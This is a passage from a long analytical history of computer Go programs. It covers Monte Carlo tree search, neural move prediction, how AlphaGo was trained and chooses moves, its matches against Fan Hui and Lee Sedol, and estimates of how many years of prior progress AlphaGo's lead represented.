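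The problem gets worse when several fights are open at once. Suppose Black has two safe groups, but each survives in only 80% of playouts. If the fights are independent, both groups survive in 64% of playouts, and with a third such group the figure falls to 51%. A tree search can correct one mistake by reading that fight to its end. With two or three fights, it has to read them in combination, and moves in one fight keep interrupting the sequences in another. Huang and Müller (2013), in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, tested ten leading programs on positions with two safe groups and on positions with seki, a standoff in which neither side can attack. A few of the best programs seemed to handle most of the positions correctly in their playouts, but search over the whole board had difficulty solving them.

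MoGo had shown this weakness, and another in handling ko, in its games against Catalin Taranu, a 5-dan professional, in March 2008. In the first 9×9 game, its position became hopeless once Taranu had established two secure groups. In the nine-stone game on the full board, MoGo killed a group early and still seemed to be ahead at move 200, according to computer-go.info. Taranu then started a ko fight and soon a bigger one, and he revived the dead group by winning the second. MoGo's cluster broke down during both games, so a shortage of computing power may have contributed.

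RAVE, the shortcut that credits a move even when a playout reaches it later, could introduce errors. Müller published a position in which White's only good move works if played immediately but loses if played later. RAVE counts the playouts in which White plays it later, so the move gets a very poor record, and Fuego, a University of Alberta program, failed to find it. But removing RAVE did not fix MoGo's mistakes in capturing races.

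Experiments with Pachi also suggest that the quality of the playouts mattered. Removing its rules for capturing and escaping lowered its rating by 563 Elo points at about 5,000 playouts a move and by 949 points at 250,000. Removing its 3×3 patterns lowered it by 324 and 502 points, respectively. The figures are not exactly comparable, because the opponent was GNU Go in the shorter searches and Fuego in the longer ones, but longer searches evidently did not make up for poor playouts.

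### More playouts, smaller gains

More computing power generally made the programs stronger, but each doubling added less than the one before. Don Dailey, an American programmer, ran an early study of this in 2008 on the 9×9 board, using MoGo and a much weaker program, FatMan. According to Grace, the lowest level gave MoGo 64 playouts a move and FatMan 1,024, which made them about equally strong, and each higher level doubled the number of playouts.

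Dailey later worried that games among versions of the same program had exaggerated the rating differences. In a mailing-list discussion with Weston (2008) and others, he compared the study's ratings with ratings based only on games against GNU Go. Over its first ten levels, MoGo gained 1,782 points in the study and 1,315 against GNU Go. Within that range, the average gain per doubling fell from 289 points over the first three doublings to 137 over the last three in the study, and from 236 to 101 against GNU Go. Gains continued to shrink at higher levels. In *Computer are strong?!*, topazg listed MoGo's ratings as 2,469, 2,580 and 2,659 at roughly 6.5, 13 and 26 seconds a move, gains of 111 and 79 points.

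Bourki and colleagues ran a similar test on both board sizes, playing MoGo against a version of itself with half as many playouts. The Elo gains in brackets are calculated from the win rates.

| Playouts a move, weaker side | Stronger side's wins on 9×9 | Stronger side's wins on 19×19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.1% (156) | 90.5% (392) |
| 4,000 | 68.7% (137) | 84.5% (295) |
| 16,000 | 66.5% (119) | 80.2% (243) |
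| 256,000 | 61.0% (78) | 58.5% (60) |

Programs gained more on the full board than on 9×9 at low numbers of playouts, but by 256,000 playouts the gain was no larger. In real games, programs on powerful hardware used at least that many.

Baudiš and Gailly tested Pachi on the full board against a different program, Fuego. Fuego always had 550,000 playouts a move, while Pachi's number rose in nine doublings from 15,625 to 8 million. Because Pachi was about three stones stronger at equal time, they made it give Fuego large point handicaps, and they repeated the test with two different handicaps to check that the handicap did not affect the result. Pachi gained about 100 points per doubling where the two programs had equal resources and about 50 at the top of the range. Baudiš and Gailly saw no sign of a plateau, but they could not test further because 5,000 games at more than nine hours each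 would have taken too long. But Bourki and colleagues cite work by Hideki Kato in which his Monte Carlo program stopped improving against GNU Go as the number of playouts grew. A ceiling may therefore depend on the program and its opponent.

Self-play exaggerated these gains for Pachi too. Going from one core to two added 380 points when Pachi played against itself, but only 150 against Fuego. Spreading the search over many machines also wasted much of their power. Against Fuego, Pachi was only 200 points stronger on 128 machines than on two, or about 33 points per doubling. According to *Forty-fourth KGS Computer Go Tournament*, The Many Faces of Go, which by then combined Monte Carlo search with its old handwritten knowledge, played worse with more than 32 cores.

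The gains were probably even smaller against people. Running Pachi with 176 times as many threads, about seven and a half doublings, raised its KGS rank from 1 dan to 3 dan, or a little over a quarter of a rank per doubling. Some of that shortfall comes from efficiency lost in splitting the search across machines. In *Go questions*, a thread on a chess-programming forum, Laskos asked how much doubling a program's speed was worth. Coulom estimated about 100 points on the full board against other programs and probably less against people. He added that some changes to Crazy Stone gained 100 points in tests against programs but almost nothing on KGS.

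Coulom estimated the gap to professionals at about five stones, or more than 1,000 Elo points, and expected that even a Crazy Stone running a million times faster would not beat them. That speedup is about 20 doublings, which would add about 2,000 points at his rate of 100 points per doubling in games between programs. His prediction implies that each doubling would gain, on average, little more than 50 points against professionals, and perhaps much less.

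These rates help explain the timing of the slowdown. If processor power doubled every two years and each doubling added 50 to 100 points, faster hardware contributed 25 to 50 points a year, or 0.1 to 0.2 of a stone at 6 dan. Progress had been much faster in the early years because better playouts, RAVE and efficient use of several cores arrived in quick succession. Once programs had adopted these methods, faster hardware alone could not sustain a gain of one and a half stones a year.

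### Small teams

Grace lists Zen, Crazy Stone, Pachi, Aya and The Many Faces of Go among the programs by individuals or pairs, and MoGo and Fuego among those from university groups. Lim Jaebum, the author of DolBaram, travelled to Japan for the 2014 UEC Cup but had to withdraw because he found a serious bug and could not fix it in time.

Team size alone explains the slowdown poorly, since equally small teams produced the rapid gains before 2012. It explains more when combined with the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Pachi had more than 80 adjustable parameters, and at most one experiment in ten led to a gain. Two changes that helped divide the search among processors each added about 30 points when Baudiš and Gailly introduced them, but after other improvements the two together added less than 10 points per doubling of the hardware.

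A gain of 10 Elo points raises a program's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 51.4%, and distinguishing that from luck takes about 5,000 games. With 250 moves a game at four seconds each, as in Pachi's more demanding tests, 5,000 games would occupy one 16-thread machine for nearly two months. Baudiš and Gailly lacked the computing time to retest most of their parameters after each improvement, so some settings may have stayed in use after they were no longer the best. A company with thousands of processors could have tested such changes much faster, but Wedd dates large corporate investment in Go programs to early 2016, or somewhat earlier in private.

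## Neural networks in Go programs and the design of AlphaGo

Some of the patterns used in the Monte Carlo programs of 2014 came from human games. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) reported that Crazy Stone's patterns predicted the expert's move in 35% of positions and their own deep neural network did so in 55%. Two of the group, Aja Huang and David Silver, worked at DeepMind. Ten months after the paper, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which used networks of this kind inside Monte Carlo tree search, beat Fan Hui.

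### Predicting expert moves

A move-prediction network takes a position as input and gives each point on the board a probability of being the next move. These probabilities depend on many adjustable values called weights. In training, a computer takes a position from a recorded game and changes the weights slightly to make the human's move more probable, and it repeats this many millions of times. Researchers then test the network on games they kept out of the training data. Its accuracy is the share of positions in which the move it rates most probable is the one the human played.

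The networks were convolutional, a design from image recognition. They treat the board as a 19×19 image, with separate input planes for black stones, white stones, liberties and other features. The first layer processes small patches of the board, and each later layer combines neighbouring results from the one before. The output for each point depends on an area roughly 11 points wide in a three-layer network, and can depend on the whole board in a twelve-layer one. Fotland's automatically collected patterns for Many Faces covered only 8×8 points and often did not include the reason for a move.

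Earlier Go programs had used small neural networks. NeuroGo, from 1996, learned by playing against itself and reached about 13 kyu on the full board. By 2013, programs that predicted expert moves, with or without neural networks, had reached 41% accuracy. They still played badly on their own, and several lost consistently to GNU Go, because the moves they got wrong could include blunders.

Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, were the first to show that a deep convolutional network could play Go reasonably well. They trained eight-layer networks on two collections, one of professional games and one of games between strong players on KGS, with about 16.5 million positions each. The networks correctly predicted 41.1% of moves in the professional games and 44.4% in the KGS games. They then played complete games without search, always choosing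 the move they rated most probable. They won 85% to 91% of their games against GNU Go and 12% to 14% against Fuego, which had 10 seconds a move on two processor threads. Clark and Storkey estimated from these results that the networks played at 4 to 5 kyu.

Maddison and colleagues trained deeper networks on 27.4 million positions from KGS. Their network also received the rank of the player to move as input, so it could learn from the many games of weaker players and still imitate a 9 dan when it played. The table compares their networks with two other move predictors. "Filters" are the separate features that each layer can detect.

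| Network or program | Accuracy | Wins against GNU Go, without search |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 layers, 128 filters | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% |
| Clark and Storkey, 8 layers | 44.4% | 86% |
| Move predictor of the program Aya | 38.8% | 6% |

Huang, a 6 dan amateur, predicted 52% of the moves in a random sample, with a margin of error of about six points. Good players often disagree about the best move, so an accuracy of 55% doesn't mean that the other 45% of the network's choices are mistakes.

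Clark and Storkey's network is an exception in the table, winning far more games than the 48% network despite its lower accuracy. This is probably because Clark and Storkey deliberately withheld the previous moves from their network. Those moves make prediction much easier, because people usually play near their opponent's last move. In earlier work by Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair, one network's accuracy fell from 34.6% to 21.8% without that information. Clark and Storkey worried that a network given the previous moves would learn to play close to the last one instead of learning to judge the position. Maddison and colleagues included previous moves and did not test this idea. Either way, accuracy is a fair guide to strength only among networks with the same inputs.

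The twelve-layer network played three Monte Carlo programs. It won 47% of games against Pachi at 10,000 playouts a move and 46% against MoGo at 100,000. With 100,000 playouts a move for its opponents, it won only 11% against Pachi and 12.5% against Fuego.

The network was more promising as a guide for search. The expert's move was among its ten most probable moves 94% of the time. Searching ten moves a turn instead of 200 reduces a search four turns deep from 1.6 billion positions to 10,000. But if the misses are independent, all four expert moves are in the top ten only about 78% of the time, so a search limited to those ten will often miss an expert move.

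Speed was also an obstacle, because a network evaluation takes far longer than a playout. Maddison and colleagues let the search continue while a graphics processor (GPU) evaluated new positions in batches of 128, and added the results about 0.15 seconds later. With 100,000 playouts a move, the search and network together won 87% of games against the network alone.

### Darkforest

Facebook's AI research group worked on the same combination. Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, described Darkforest, whose twelve-layer network had 384 filters per layer. They trained later versions to predict the next three moves instead of one, hoping the network would learn something about plans. During play, the program used only the first predicted move.

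Their accuracy of about 57% was only two percentage points above the earlier result, but the effect on win rates was much larger. All the networks in this table played without search.

| Network | Pachi, 10,000 playouts | Pachi, 100,000 playouts | Fuego, 100,000 playouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maddison and colleagues | 47.4% | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| darkforest | 71.5% | 27.3% | 56.7% |
| darkfores1 | 88.7% | 59.0% | 78.0% |
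| darkfores2 | 94.3% | 72.6% | 89.7% |

By the Elo formula, going from an 11% to a 72.6% win rate against Pachi is a gain of about 530 points. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different versions of Pachi, but the difference is too large to come from that alone. It suggests that average accuracy misses much of what decides games. Better accuracy on the few moves that save or kill a group can add far more strength than better accuracy on hundreds of routine moves. Predicting three moves instead of one accounted for 10 to 15 percentage points of the win rate against Pachi with 10,000 playouts.

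On KGS, darkfores2 held a stable rank of 3 dan against human players, which Pachi had needed 64 machines to reach in 2011. Tian and Zhu wrote that the network took the whole board into account and played good shapes, but sometimes lost a large group by making an elementary mistake in a capturing race or failing to make two eyes. It also occasionally misjudged ladders, so they added a small search to handle them.

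Tree search should help with such mistakes because it reads out the sequence. Tian and Zhu's search considered only the network's top few moves and waited for the network to evaluate each new position before continuing. With 1,000 playouts a move and the top three moves, the first network with search won 92% of games against the same network alone. For darkfores2 the figure was 79%, probably because the stronger network made fewer mistakes for the search to correct.

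The full program, darkfmcts3, ran 75,000 playouts a move on 44 GPUs and held a stable 5 dan rank on KGS. That was close to the best Monte Carlo programs, though one rank below Crazy Stone's peak. Some of its remaining errors came from restricting the search to three or five candidate moves, which could exclude the only move that saved a group. It also valued ko moves too highly, and like other Monte Carlo programs it played badly once it was losing.

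### Other programs in early 2016

Neural networks spread quickly among the small teams. *Hundred and nineteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2016) records that at least three of the eight programs in the January 2016 event used them, including Aya and HiraBot. Zen came first, DolBaram second and darkfmcts3 third. The tournament report also records that darkfmcts3 ran out of time in a won position against Zen. Each program had 29 minutes, then 30 seconds for every ten moves (KGS, 2016).

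Tian and Zhu claimed that darkfmcts3 would otherwise have won the tournament. That is uncertain, because a win over Zen would have tied it with DolBaram at six wins each, and it had already lost to DolBaram. Darkforest did better later that year, finishing second at the ninth UEC Cup, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017).

Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen, may have been stronger than any of these. Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* reports that it briefly ranked about 7 dan on KGS in January 2016, reportedly because it had started using neural networks. It ran on a 24-core server, according to Life in 19x19's *Computers reach 6d on KGS*. In February, Zen beat Atsushi Ida, an 8-dan professional, with a four-stone handicap on the same kind of server. One win at that handicap shows only that Zen was probably around 5 dan or better, and a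 brief spell at 7 dan is not firm evidence either. But both results predate the three-stone win over Kobayashi Koichi, and programs without a value network were evidently improving again.

### How DeepMind trained AlphaGo

AlphaGo has three networks and a fast playout policy, which DeepMind trained in sequence. By Brundage's count, 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's first policy network, which had 13 layers, to predict moves from 28.4 million positions in KGS games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan. The most accurate version reached 57.0% accuracy, and the smaller, faster version used in the Fan Hui match reached 55.4%. The network's 48 input planes included stones, liberties and the number of stones a move would capture. They also included the results of a search that checked whether a move would capture a string in a ladder or escape from one. AlphaGo therefore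 contained some programmed Go knowledge, though much less than Many Faces or Crazy Stone.

**Improvement by self-play.** Predicting human moves is a slightly different goal from winning, so DeepMind made a copy of the policy network and had it play about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. After each batch of games, the training program made the winners' moves more probable and the losers' moves less probable. This also rewards the winners' bad moves, but bad moves occur more often in losses, so the errors tend to cancel over many games.

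Without search, the improved network won 85% of games against Pachi at 100,000 playouts a move. Silver and colleagues compared this with the previous best result of 11%, a difference of about 660 Elo points. Darkfores2, from around the same time, had won 72.6% without self-play training. The improved network's advantage over Darkfores2 was only about 130 points, though the Pachi versions again differed.

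AlphaGo's search used the original network to suggest moves because it worked better there than the improved one. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because human players choose a wider range of promising moves, while self-play had concentrated the improved network on one favourite. They still needed the improved network for the next stage.

The value network takes a position and returns a single number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). Earlier programs evaluated positions with hand-written functions or playouts.

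DeepMind first trained the value network on complete KGS games. A 200-move game provides 200 positions that share one result, and each position differs from the next by only one stone, so the network largely memorised who had won each game. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones.

The solution was to take only one position from each game, which required 30 million games. The program produced them as follows:

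1. It picked a random point in the game, and the original policy network played both sides up to it.
2. It played one legal move completely at random, to make the positions more varied.
3. The improved policy network played both sides to the end.
4. It saved the position just after the random move, together with the final result.

After training on these positions, the value network had an error of 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions, so it was no longer memorising much. It estimates who would win if the improved policy network played both sides, not who would win under perfect play. That is still a much better standard than the result of nearly random playouts. A single evaluation was more accurate than the average of 100 fast playouts at every stage of the game, and came close to the accuracy of playouts by the improved policy network while using 15,000 times less computation.

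In a mailing-list discussion of the paper by Silver and colleagues, one programmer recalled that another list member had already tried to train a network on win rates the previous February. A second programmer wrote that the value network did "what computer go failed at for over 20 years".

AlphaGo also ran ordinary playouts, and a policy network was far too slow for them. DeepMind therefore trained a fast playout policy on 8 million positions from the Tygem server. This policy was a simple formula that used 3×3 patterns around each possible move and slightly larger patterns around the previous move. It predicted only 24.2% of human moves but took 2 microseconds to choose one, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

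### How AlphaGo chooses a move

The search has the same four steps as other Monte Carlo tree searches, with a different rule for selecting moves and a different way of evaluating positions. At each position in the tree, AlphaGo follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N_total / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move. P is the probability the policy network assigned to the move, N is the number of simulations that have gone through it, and N_total is the number that have gone through any move from this position. The constant c was 5 in the match against Fan Hui.

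The second part is an exploration bonus, like the one in UCB1. UCB1 gives the same bonus to all moves with the same number of visits, so it must spend simulations on hopeless ones. AlphaGo's bonus is proportional to P, which directs the early simulations to moves that a strong human might play. As N grows, the bonus shrinks and the choice of move depends mainly on the results in Q.

When the search reaches a new position at the edge of the tree, called a leaf, AlphaGo evaluates it twice. The value network gives v, and a playout to the end of the game gives z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The combined value is

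V = (1 − λ)v + λz

with λ = 0.5 in AlphaGo, so the two count equally.

Suppose that AlphaGo has run 100 simulations from a position in which only three moves have any real probability. These are invented numbers:

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.35 | 36 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The policy network gives move C a low probability, but the move has done well in its four simulations, so AlphaGo selects it. At the leaf, the value network returns v = 0.30, a small advantage, and the playout ends in a loss, so z = −1. The combined value is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.35.

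AlphaGo adds this result to every move on the path back to the start. C now has five simulations, and its average falls from 0.20 to (4 × 0.20 − 0.35) / 5 = 0.09. Its bonus falls to 0.42, bringing its total to 0.51, so the next simulation goes to A. If the playout had been a win, V would have been 0.65, C's average would have risen to 0.29, and the search would have tried C again. After many thousands of simulations, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most often.

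A very low P can keep a good move out of the search. If the policy network gives a move a probability of one in 10,000, its bonus after 10,000 simulations is only 0.05, and AlphaGo may not have tried it yet. Unlike Darkforest's shortlist, the rule never excludes a move completely, but the search can still take a long time to try a strong move that people rarely play.

AlphaGo kept separate averages of the value network's evaluations and the playout results, and combined them when choosing a move. It added a position to the tree only after more than about 40 visits, and used a quick pattern-based estimate of P until the policy network's output was ready. To stop its 40 search threads from all exploring the same line, it temporarily counted three losses against any move that a thread was already examining. It did not use RAVE, which gave no apparent benefit once the policy network was guiding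 the search.

### Removing one component at a time

Silver and colleagues switched off parts of AlphaGo to test how much each contributed. Every version had five seconds a move on the same machine. Versions without the policy network used the quick pattern-based estimate instead, which still gave them a rough guide to which moves looked natural.

| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo rating |
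|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| Yes, without search | No | No | 1,517 |
| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |

Removing the value network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 474 points, removing the playouts lowered it by 713, and removing the policy network lowered it by 813. These figures can't be added up, because each part's contribution depends on which others are present. The value network, for example, added 620 points to a version with playouts and no policy network, but only 474 to a version with both. Removing one network also left more of the eight GPUs free for the other, which probably makes each network look a little less important than it was.

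Adding the policy network to a search with playouts raised the rating by 959 points, the largest single gain in the table. That version had no value network, yet it was rated almost 490 points above Crazy Stone and won 98% of their games. It still won 53% when it gave Crazy Stone a four-stone handicap. Much of AlphaGo's lead over older programs therefore came from using a good move predictor in an otherwise fairly conventional search, an approach other teams were already trying.

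Darkfmcts3 had the same main parts and a network of similar accuracy, so it is puzzling that it did no better than about 5 dan on KGS. Part of the reason may be that it used the network's probabilities only to draw up a shortlist of moves and ignored them when choosing among those moves. Its playouts were also slightly worse than Pachi's. The gap may also reflect different tests, since a lead over other programs tends to shrink against people. Nobody appears to have played the two programs against each other.

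The version with the value network and no playouts also beat the older programs, with a rating of 2,177 against Crazy Stone's 1,929. It still searched a tree, although Brundage took its result as a sign that AlphaGo could outperform those programs even without Monte Carlo tree search. Without any search, the policy network was rated 1,517, about 410 points below Crazy Stone.

Using both evaluations worked much better than using either alone, and the combined version won at least 95% of its games against every other version. Silver and colleagues explained that the two have different strengths. The value network approximates the result of games between strong players, while a playout follows weaker play but scores the final position exactly. Their errors probably differ too. Playouts often misplay capturing races that any competent player would judge correctly, and the value network learned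 from games in which both sides usually played such races better. The value network may be less reliable when the result depends on half a point or one exact sequence, and a playout can help in those positions. The tests show that the combination works but don't check this explanation directly.

### Results against other programs

On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 even games against the five other programs in DeepMind's tournament. Its one loss was apparently to Zen, the only opponent against which its published win rate is below 100%. It also played three of them with a four-stone handicap.

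| Program | Elo rating | AlphaGo's wins when giving four stones |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, distributed | 3,140 | – |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 2,890 | – |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 | 77% |
| Zen | 1,888 | 86% |
| Pachi | 1,298 | 99% |
| Fuego | 1,148 | – |
| GNU Go | 431 | – |

Single-machine AlphaGo was thus 961 points ahead of Crazy Stone, and the distributed version was 1,211 ahead. The handicap games provide a rough check of the gap in stones. Four stones were worth three free moves in this tournament, and AlphaGo's 77% score corresponds to another 210 points, or about one more move at Crazy Stone's level. The gap was therefore about four stones, which matches 961 points at 230 or 240 points a stone.

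Apart from GNU Go, these rivals were all conventional Monte Carlo programs. DeepMind's tournament did not include darkfmcts3 or Zen19X, so the table overstates AlphaGo's lead over the strongest programs that existed when the results came out in January 2016. Brundage thought including them would narrow the gap only slightly. If Zen19X was 7 dan, it was one rank above the Crazy Stone and Zen in the table, which supports his view.

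### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

The distributed version played Fan Hui at DeepMind's offices in London from 5 to 9 October 2015, with one formal and one informal game each day. Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional and had won the last three European championships. AlphaGo won the first formal game by 2.5 points and the other four by resignation, becoming the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan Hui won two of the five informal games, on the first and last days. Only the formal games counted toward the match result, as agreed beforehand, but the informal ones are just as useful for estimating AlphaGo's strength, at least at fast time limits.

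AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in these games than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. The policy network steered the search away from most bad moves, and the value network helped it evaluate the positions it reached more accurately.

Fan Hui was far below the top professionals, and several commentators expected Lee Sedol to be too strong for AlphaGo. Brundage put Lee's level at about 3,500 on the scale that rated the distributed version at 3,140. By those numbers, the October version would have won about 11% of its games against Lee and had about a one in 1,400 chance of winning at least four out of five.

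AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played five games in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 for a $1 million prize. Each player had two hours per game, followed by three one-minute overtime periods. AlphaGo won the first three games, Lee won the fourth and AlphaGo won the fifth. All five games ended by resignation.

In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move surprised the professional commentators. Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional, called it creative and unique, and most professionals would not have considered it. Later, AlphaGo made some moves that looked like mistakes, and observers could not tell who was leading. Some of these probably gave up points to make the win safer, since AlphaGo's search, like MoGo's, ignores the winning margin. Lee said afterwards that he had never felt ahead.

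The October version was almost certainly weaker than the one that beat Lee. Even if its rating from the ten games with Fan Hui was 250 points too low, it would have had only about a 5% chance of winning four or more games out of five against Lee. Longer thinking time may account for some of the difference, but DeepMind had also kept working on the program, with Fan Hui's help. Cho Hanseung, a professional who watched the first game, thought the program had improved greatly since October.

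The match gives only a loose estimate of how strong the March version was. Winning 80% of games corresponds to a lead of about 240 points over Lee, or a rating near 3,740. With five games, the true win rate could plausibly be between 28% and over 99%, so AlphaGo could have been anywhere from 160 points weaker than Lee to 900 points stronger. Its successors, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, left less doubt about whether programs had passed the best professionals.

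## How many years of earlier progress AlphaGo represented

DeepMind's ratings put AlphaGo four to five dan above Crazy Stone, the strongest older program in its tournament. How many years of progress that gap represents depends on how fast programs had been improving. It would equal about one year of progress at a rate of five dan a year, but about half a century at one dan every ten years.

### Measuring a jump in years

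The definition in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes this comparison directly. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, expresses the size of a jump as the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. Some of that improvement would usually have come anyway, so a second figure is useful too:

years of progress = J / r

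years ahead of trend = J / r − t

J is the gap in strength between the new program and the previous best one, r is the yearly rate of improvement before the jump, and t is the number of years between the two programs. If programs have been gaining one stone a year, a new one that is five stones stronger than the previous best represents J/r = 5 years of progress. If it appears two years after the previous best, the trend already predicted two of those years of progress, so it is J/r − t = 3 years ahead of trend.

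J and r must be in the same unit, which is easy to get wrong in Go. The calculation also requires deciding which program was the previous best and which years to use for the rate. AI Impacts leaves the choice of trend to judgment. In Go this choice matters most, because halving r doubles the answer.

### How fast programs had been improving

Grace concluded in 2013 that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. Progress in the Ing challenges was slightly under a stone a year but uneven. Ranks on KGS, including a list of programs that had held a rank for at least 20 consecutive rated games, also rose by about a stone a year. For the early years she relied on estimates by Fotland and by Sensei's Library, a Go wiki. Fotland warned her that the early data were poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments.

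The games in earlier sections suggest a slightly lower figure. HandTalk was at about 5½ kyu in November 1997 and Zen at about 5½ dan in March 2012, a gain of ten ranks in 14.3 years, or 0.7 a year. The London program of 1973 played at about 22 kyu, and Crazy Stone reached 6 dan on KGS in 2014, a gain of 27 ranks in 41 years, or 0.66 a year. These ranks come from different systems, but an error of a few ranks at either end would change the rate by only about a tenth. "About one stone a year" is a fair but probably generous rounding.

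According to Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, programs surpassed human beginners by 1987 and the best humans in 2017. If a beginner is 30 kyu and the best professionals are 9 dan, programs gained 38 ranks in at least 30 years, or less than 1.3 ranks a year. That rate includes AlphaGo's contribution, so it is too high to use as the rate of progress before AlphaGo.

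Thompson and colleagues found that programs gained an average of 84 Elo points a year from the 1970s onwards. This figure has the same problem, because their period includes AlphaGo and its successors, which raises the average and makes AlphaGo's jump look smaller by comparison.

AlphaGo's 1,211-point lead over Crazy Stone also can't be divided by Thompson and colleagues' 84 points a year to get 14.4 years of progress, because the two figures use different rating scales. Thompson and colleagues worked out each program's rank from its opponent and handicap, then converted the ranks using the European Go Federation's scale. One amateur rank is worth 100 points on that scale and about 230 on DeepMind's, which was used to measure AlphaGo's lead.

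The two figures use different rating scales, so they need to be converted to ranks. Eighty-four European points a year is 0.84 of a rank, and AlphaGo's lead of 1,211 DeepMind points is 5.3 ranks, so the lead equals about 6.3 years of earlier progress. Even this is approximate, because the line fitted by Thompson and colleagues may itself combine two scales. They also give ratings of 5,135 for AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, and 3,800 for the best human. Neither rating can come from the European conversion, in which a 9-dan professional has 2,940 points.

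Shorter periods give very different rates. Programs gained about one and a half stones a year from 2008 to early 2012, but only a quarter to half a stone a year after that. Crazy Stone took 26 months to go from 5 to 6 dan on KGS. The table applies each rate to the same lead of 5.3 stones.

| Period and source of the rate | Stones a year | Years of progress in 5.3 stones |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012, handicap games | 1.5 | 3.5 |
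| Three decades to 2013, Grace | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| 1970s onwards, Thompson and colleagues | 0.84 | 6.3 |
| 1997–2012, HandTalk to Zen | 0.70 | 7.5 |
| 1973–2014, London program to Crazy Stone | 0.66 | 8.0 |
| 2012–2014, Crazy Stone on KGS | 0.46 | 11.4 |
| After early 2012, lowest plausible rate | 0.25 | 21 |

The last two rows show how unstable the measure becomes when progress is slow. If Crazy Stone's true gain in those 26 months was close to two ranks, AlphaGo's lead would equal 5.7 years of progress. As the gain approaches zero, the number of years grows without limit, even though AlphaGo's strength stays the same. A figure such as 21 years therefore mostly reflects how little the older programs improved after 2012.

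### AlphaGo's lead over different programs

Based on the handicap record on computer-go.info, AlphaGo represented at least 3½ years of earlier progress, at one stone a year. Zen's win over Takemiya with a four-stone handicap in March 2012 puts Zen at about 5½ dan. AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol four years later puts AlphaGo at 9 dan or higher in the site's conversion, at least 3½ stones stronger. The gap could be much larger, because the site lists no game in which AlphaGo gave a person handicap stones.

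If programs had improved by one stone a year from Zen's level in March 2012, they would have reached 9 dan in September 2015. By this minimum estimate, AlphaGo's win in March 2016 came half a year behind the old trend.

Zen beat Kobayashi Koichi with a three-stone handicap eight days after the Lee match ended. That result puts Zen at about 6½ dan, at least 2½ stones below AlphaGo. Both results are from the same month, so there is no interval to subtract, but a single win leaves Zen's strength uncertain by a stone or so.

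DeepMind's ratings give a specific figure for AlphaGo's lead rather than a minimum. In the tournament run by Silver and colleagues, the distributed version of AlphaGo led Crazy Stone by 5.3 dan at 230 rating points per dan, or 6.1 dan at 200. The single-machine version led by 4.2 dan at 230. The tournament used a 2015 version of Crazy Stone, so less than a year separated the two programs.

AlphaGo's lead over Zen is smaller when estimated through their results against human players. Dickhut beat Zen 3–1 in October 2015, which corresponds to a lead of about 190 Elo points, or 0.8 of a rank. Fan Hui's European rating was 212 points, or 2.1 ranks, above Dickhut's. AlphaGo's eight wins in ten games against Fan Hui add about one more rank. The total is about four ranks, compared with the 5.4 dan between the distributed version and Zen in DeepMind's ratings.

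This estimate rests on only 14 games. Fan Hui's European rating may also be out of date, because computer-go.info lists the same figure for him in 2009 and 2015. But one would expect a lower result, since leads measured in games between programs often shrink against people. Four to five and a half stones seems a reasonable range for October 2015.

Treating Facebook's darkfmcts3, one of the new neural-network programs, as the previous best makes AlphaGo's lead larger, because darkfmcts3 ranked below Crazy Stone on KGS. Brundage points out that darkfmcts3 had improved by two or three dan within a few months. But that improvement didn't raise the highest rank any program had reached, so it isn't a suitable measure of how fast computer Go was improving before AlphaGo.

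Zen19X is the more serious candidate. If its brief 7 dan rank in January 2016 reflected its true strength, AlphaGo's lead falls to about 4.3 stones. Zen19X was not strictly a predecessor, because it reached that rank three months after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, but the comparison is still fair because DeepMind did not publish its paper until 28 January. Zen19X therefore shows roughly what a small team could achieve without AlphaGo's example.

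Including Zen19X also raises the recent rate of progress. Going from 5 dan in January 2012 to 7 dan in January 2016 is half a rank a year, compared with Crazy Stone's 0.46. At half a rank a year, a lead of 4.3 stones equals 8.5 years of progress.

The version that beat Lee was further ahead. Its 4–1 win suggests a rating of about 3,740, which is 7.9 dan above Crazy Stone, but a lead of anywhere from about 6 to 11 dan is plausible.

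By then, however, the previous best program was AlphaGo's own October version. The newer version was an estimated 600 points, or 2.6 dan, stronger after five months. This was a second jump, about 2.2 years ahead of the trend of one stone a year. The 7.9 dan total combines both jumps.

The next table compares all these cases. Subtracting the interval from either of the last two columns gives the number of years ahead of trend.

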